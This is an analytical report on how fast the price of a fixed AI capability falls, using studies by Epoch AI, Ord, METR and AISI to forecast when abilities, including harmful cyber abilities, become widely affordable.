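| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024–November 2025 | GPQA Diamond; OTIS Mock AIME; SWE-bench Verified | 5.3x; 11.7x; 4.7x |
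| Roodman | Cheapest cost of reaching a fixed score | 2023–2026 | Five: maths, science, games | 13x (75x at first, 4.7x after two years) |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price per token, all models on sale | January 2025–July 2026 | Capability scale built from 64 benchmarks | 1.7x |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price per completed task | April 2025–July 2026 | Same scale | No fall established |

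## Using the trend to forecast diffusion and access

Forecasting when an ability will become affordable takes three numbers: its price today, the price its users could pay, and the rate at which the price falls. If the rate is constant,

waiting time in years = ln(current price / affordable price) / ln(annual reduction factor)

Suppose a task costs $1,000 today and will come into wide use once it costs $1. The price must fall 1,000-fold, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9.

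| Annual reduction factor | Source of the rate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 4.3 years |
| 13x | Roodman, average | 2.7 years |
| 50x | Epoch AI 2025, median | 1.8 years |
| 900x | Epoch AI 2025, fastest trend | 1.0 year |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate at which prices fall, so the fastest estimated rate, which is 180 times the slowest, shortens the wait only about fourfold. Uncertainty within a single study still matters. The 90% interval around the 5x estimate runs from 2.4x to 11.5x, which puts the date anywhere from about three to eight years away. A tenfold error in estimating what users can pay shifts the forecast by another 1.4 years if prices fall 5x a year, or 0.9 years if they fall 13x.

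### Why the age of an ability matters

No single rate fits an ability throughout its life. In Roodman's data, prices fall by about 75x a year just after a model first reaches a score and by about 4.7x a year two years later. A forecast that allows for this needs a curve. Let g(a) be the natural logarithm of the annual reduction factor when the ability is a years old. After T years, the price has fallen by a factor of

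exp( ∫₀ᵀ g(a) da )

If g declines in a straight line from ln 75 to ln 4.7 over two years and then stays there, a task that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it gets cheaper on this schedule:

| Price reached | Constant 13x a year | Slowing from 75x to 4.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 11 months | 7 months |
| $10 | 22 months | 16 months |
| $1 | 32 months | 32 months |

The two forecasts happen to give the same date for $1, but the curve reaches $100 four months sooner. They differ much more for older abilities. A task that still costs $1,000 two years after a model first managed it is past its fastest price falls. At 4.7x a year, its price would take another 4.5 years to reach $1, compared with 2.7 years at the constant rate.

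The end of the curve is the least certain part. If the decline slowed to 2x a year after the second year, the price would take 18 months instead of eight to fall from about $3 to $1. Some prices may already be falling that slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found a decline of 1.7x a year for the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores, and at that rate a 1,000-fold drop takes 13 years.

### How past extrapolations turned out

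In December 2024, the cheapest model at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond cost $0.12 per million tokens. If the price had kept falling at Epoch AI's median rate of 50x a year, it would have reached $0.0008 by late March 2026 and about $0.0003 by mid-2026.

Actual prices stayed far above that. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected the prices of 318 models on 28 March 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. The lowest input price was $0.01 per million tokens, about 13 times the extrapolated figure. The gap for GPT-4-level models was at least this large, because the $0.01 models may not match GPT-4 and a blended price would be no lower than the input price. If one of them did match GPT-4, the price at that level had fallen by at most 7x a year.

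The price of GPT-4-level performance may have fallen much more slowly. *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026), a market commentary from the fund manager GSFM, puts it at $0.05 in January 2026, which implies a fall of only 2.2x a year since December 2024. The figure is rough, and GSFM also dates GPT-4's release eight months too late.

One reason for the failure is that the 50x median relied heavily on the wave of cheap models in 2024. Du's index of quality per dollar rose 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024, then by less than 4% over the following year. Du estimates that the cost of equal quality fell by 99.3% from early 2023 to late 2025, or about 6x a year. Another likely reason is that further price cuts had stopped mattering to most buyers. At $0.12, a customer can process hundreds of thousands of words for the price of a few sheets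 of paper, so developers gain more by offering a better model at the same price.

The same 50x rate would have been too low for a newer ability. In Roodman and Bye's example, the cost of o3-mini's score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in just under 18 months from January 2025, while 50x a year implies a fall of roughly 330-fold. One hand-picked example can't validate the rate, but this case and the median's failure on a threshold that was already 21 months old fit the pattern of fast early falls and slow later ones.

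In *Three Observations* (February 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a more moderate rule, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months". This rate is within the range of later task-cost estimates and would cut the cost of the $1,000 task to $1 in three years.

Altman's supporting example is much weaker than the 10x rule. In the passage, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman writes that the price per token dropped about 150x from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Du's price records show the input price falling only sixfold, from $30 to $5. Altman may have had GPT-4o mini in mind, a smaller model whose input price of $0.15 was 200 times lower than GPT-4's. But a 150-fold fall over those 16 months would be about 43x a year, so the example doesn't fit a 10x rule even if his figure is right.

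### Does the cost burden last?

The waiting-time formula starts from the price at which an ability first appears. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this starting price is rising because recent progress depends on models that reason at greater length.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built from. Its developer had added reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful answers. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose by 34 percentage points. Ord attributes 6 points to better answers at the same length and 28 to reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the mock AIME. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for the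 extra reasoning with every answer.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. He estimates from the slopes of OpenAI's charts that 10,000 times as much of this training gives the same benefit as 100 times as much inference. He expects such training to become too expensive to expand much further, which would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn computing power into better performance.

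Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden may be large at first but need not persist. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the newer model's tokens cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about 3x in eight months, equivalent to about 5x a year.

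Denain gives the example of replicating the web interface of a complex economic model, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the price falls 10x a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5x a year, the lower end of Denain's range, it would cost $2,000 after two years. Denain doubts the 10,000-fold estimate because it relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and because better training methods could change the slope. But he accepts that prices may start to fall more slowly. Models probably can't shrink indefinitely and remain capable agents, and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

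Ord writes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that users would have to wait for costs to come down after a model first reaches a new ability. Denain agrees that costs can be significant in the short run. Ord and Denain disagree about how long the wait is and whether it is growing.

Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. If the starting price of each new ability rises by a factor k per year and then falls by a factor r per year, the wait for it to reach a fixed affordable price grows by ln k / ln r years for every year of progress at the frontier. The wait grows by about five months a year with k = 3 and r = 13, and by nearly 22 months a year with k = 18 and r = 5. Affordable models keep improving in both cases, but at 70% of the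 frontier's pace in the first and 36% in the second. The estimates of k are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so k is much less certain than r.

A fixed affordable price is also the wrong standard for some abilities, because buyers will pay more for a week of an engineer's work than for an hour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that use more computing power because they do bigger jobs from models whose cost rises as a share of what a human would charge. Only the second kind of change makes AI less competitive with human labour. According to the post, most progress in 2025 probably came from bigger jobs, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

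Ord tried to answer this with a METR chart of how long a task agents could complete on a given budget, with length measured by the time the task takes a human. The models' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 per hour of human work for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that the chart included few models and that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's prices.

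METR's data on individual runs support a more optimistic view. Successful runs near the limit of current models' ability cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, with no upward trend, based on the tokens used in each run and OpenRouter prices. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29. Ord's method implies a budget above $10 for tasks of that length, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest successes by the length of a shorter, typical task.

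In the same data, the length of task that models can complete half the time has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether spending is unlimited or kept below 1/32 of the human cost. These figures probably make AI look somewhat better than it is, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. However, this affects the level of costs more than the trend, and costs still show no upward trend when failed runs are counted.

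Gundlach and colleagues compared progress under different spending caps. Progress on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified was similar at every budget, but roughly half the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending. Rising frontier costs therefore seem to delay access more in some fields than in others, and METR's software tasks can't show how large the delay is in every field.

Even a short delay gives an advantage to whoever can pay first. In an interview recorded in May 2025, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord recalls that anyone could once use the best AI system in the world for $20 a month. OpenAI had since added a subscription at ten times that price. Ord worries most about a company or government privately spending enormous sums on inference for its own purposes. Market prices give no information about such use, and a later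 fall in price doesn't undo the first user's gains.

### What the price leaves out

A price forecast assumes that someone will sell the ability. Developers can refuse particular requests or customers, or withdraw a model, but not once they have published its weights. When an open-weight model will catch up therefore needs a separate forecast.

Epoch AI found that, on its combined index of capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag depends on the test used, as the price does. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The longer figure is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar work.

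Published weights are of little use without hardware to run them. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months in chatbot ratings by human users. The longer lag in human ratings fits Epoch AI's warning that small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's running list of its research on open models, *Open-weight models*, included no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

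The estimate also depends on how long the model reasons. An RTX 5090's memory must hold the model's weights, a working record of the text so far, and some overhead. Epoch AI calculates that with 8,000 tokens of text, the card can run a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens, which increases the working record from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes and, by the same arithmetic, leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. A home user who needs long reasoning may therefore wait longer than the published lag.

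Poor reliability can delay the use of a model that is already affordable and available. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capability index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer must also pay for checking and correcting the output, so a 1,000-fold drop in the price of an attempt may reduce the total cost of a finished job only slightly.

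Falling prices also increase demand, as Altman pointed out alongside the 10x rule. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, whereas new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. According to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Extrapolating a past price trend assumes that supply will keep up with demand. If demand keeps growing faster, providers may ration access or stop cutting prices even as their models become more efficient.

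### How long a harmful ability stays with a few

Governments can use the same calculation to estimate how long a harmful ability will remain limited to well-funded actors. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described how gains in computing efficiency spread AI capabilities. They argued that those who can spend the most reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders time to act before others can afford it.

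An attacker needs both an affordable price and a model without effective safeguards, so the defenders' window to prepare closes when both are available. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 when a closed model first makes it possible, and criminals will pay $1,000. The price takes about 18 months to fall that far at 13x a year, and one year at 50x. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, the criminals must still wait for the price to fall. If the attack costs $500 from the start, the window closes as soon as the weights are public, or earlier if the closed model's safeguards fail. Anyone planning defences should use the faster rates, while a cautious forecast of benefits should use the slower ones.

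The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the first part of this window for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is 6 to 7 months.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold difference is close to what a rate of 13x a year predicts. But DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a 45-fold drop in five months, while the same rate predicts a threefold drop. A single open-weight release can thus make a price available more than a year earlier than the trend predicts.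 The saving may not extend to long attacks, because V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated 32-step network intrusion.

Some harmful abilities are already cheap enough that the price offers little protection. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The formula still gives a wait of years for a hobbyist with a budget of $1, but a criminal group that expects to earn more than $1,000 from an exploit doesn't have to wait.

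In its 2025 review, Epoch AI uses the consumer-hardware lag to predict that any frontier capability will be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. This is a reasonable planning assumption for abilities like those Epoch measured, mainly knowledge, reasoning and chat. It is less reliable for long cyberattacks that need far more computing power than a gaming card can supply. AISI cautions that its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.
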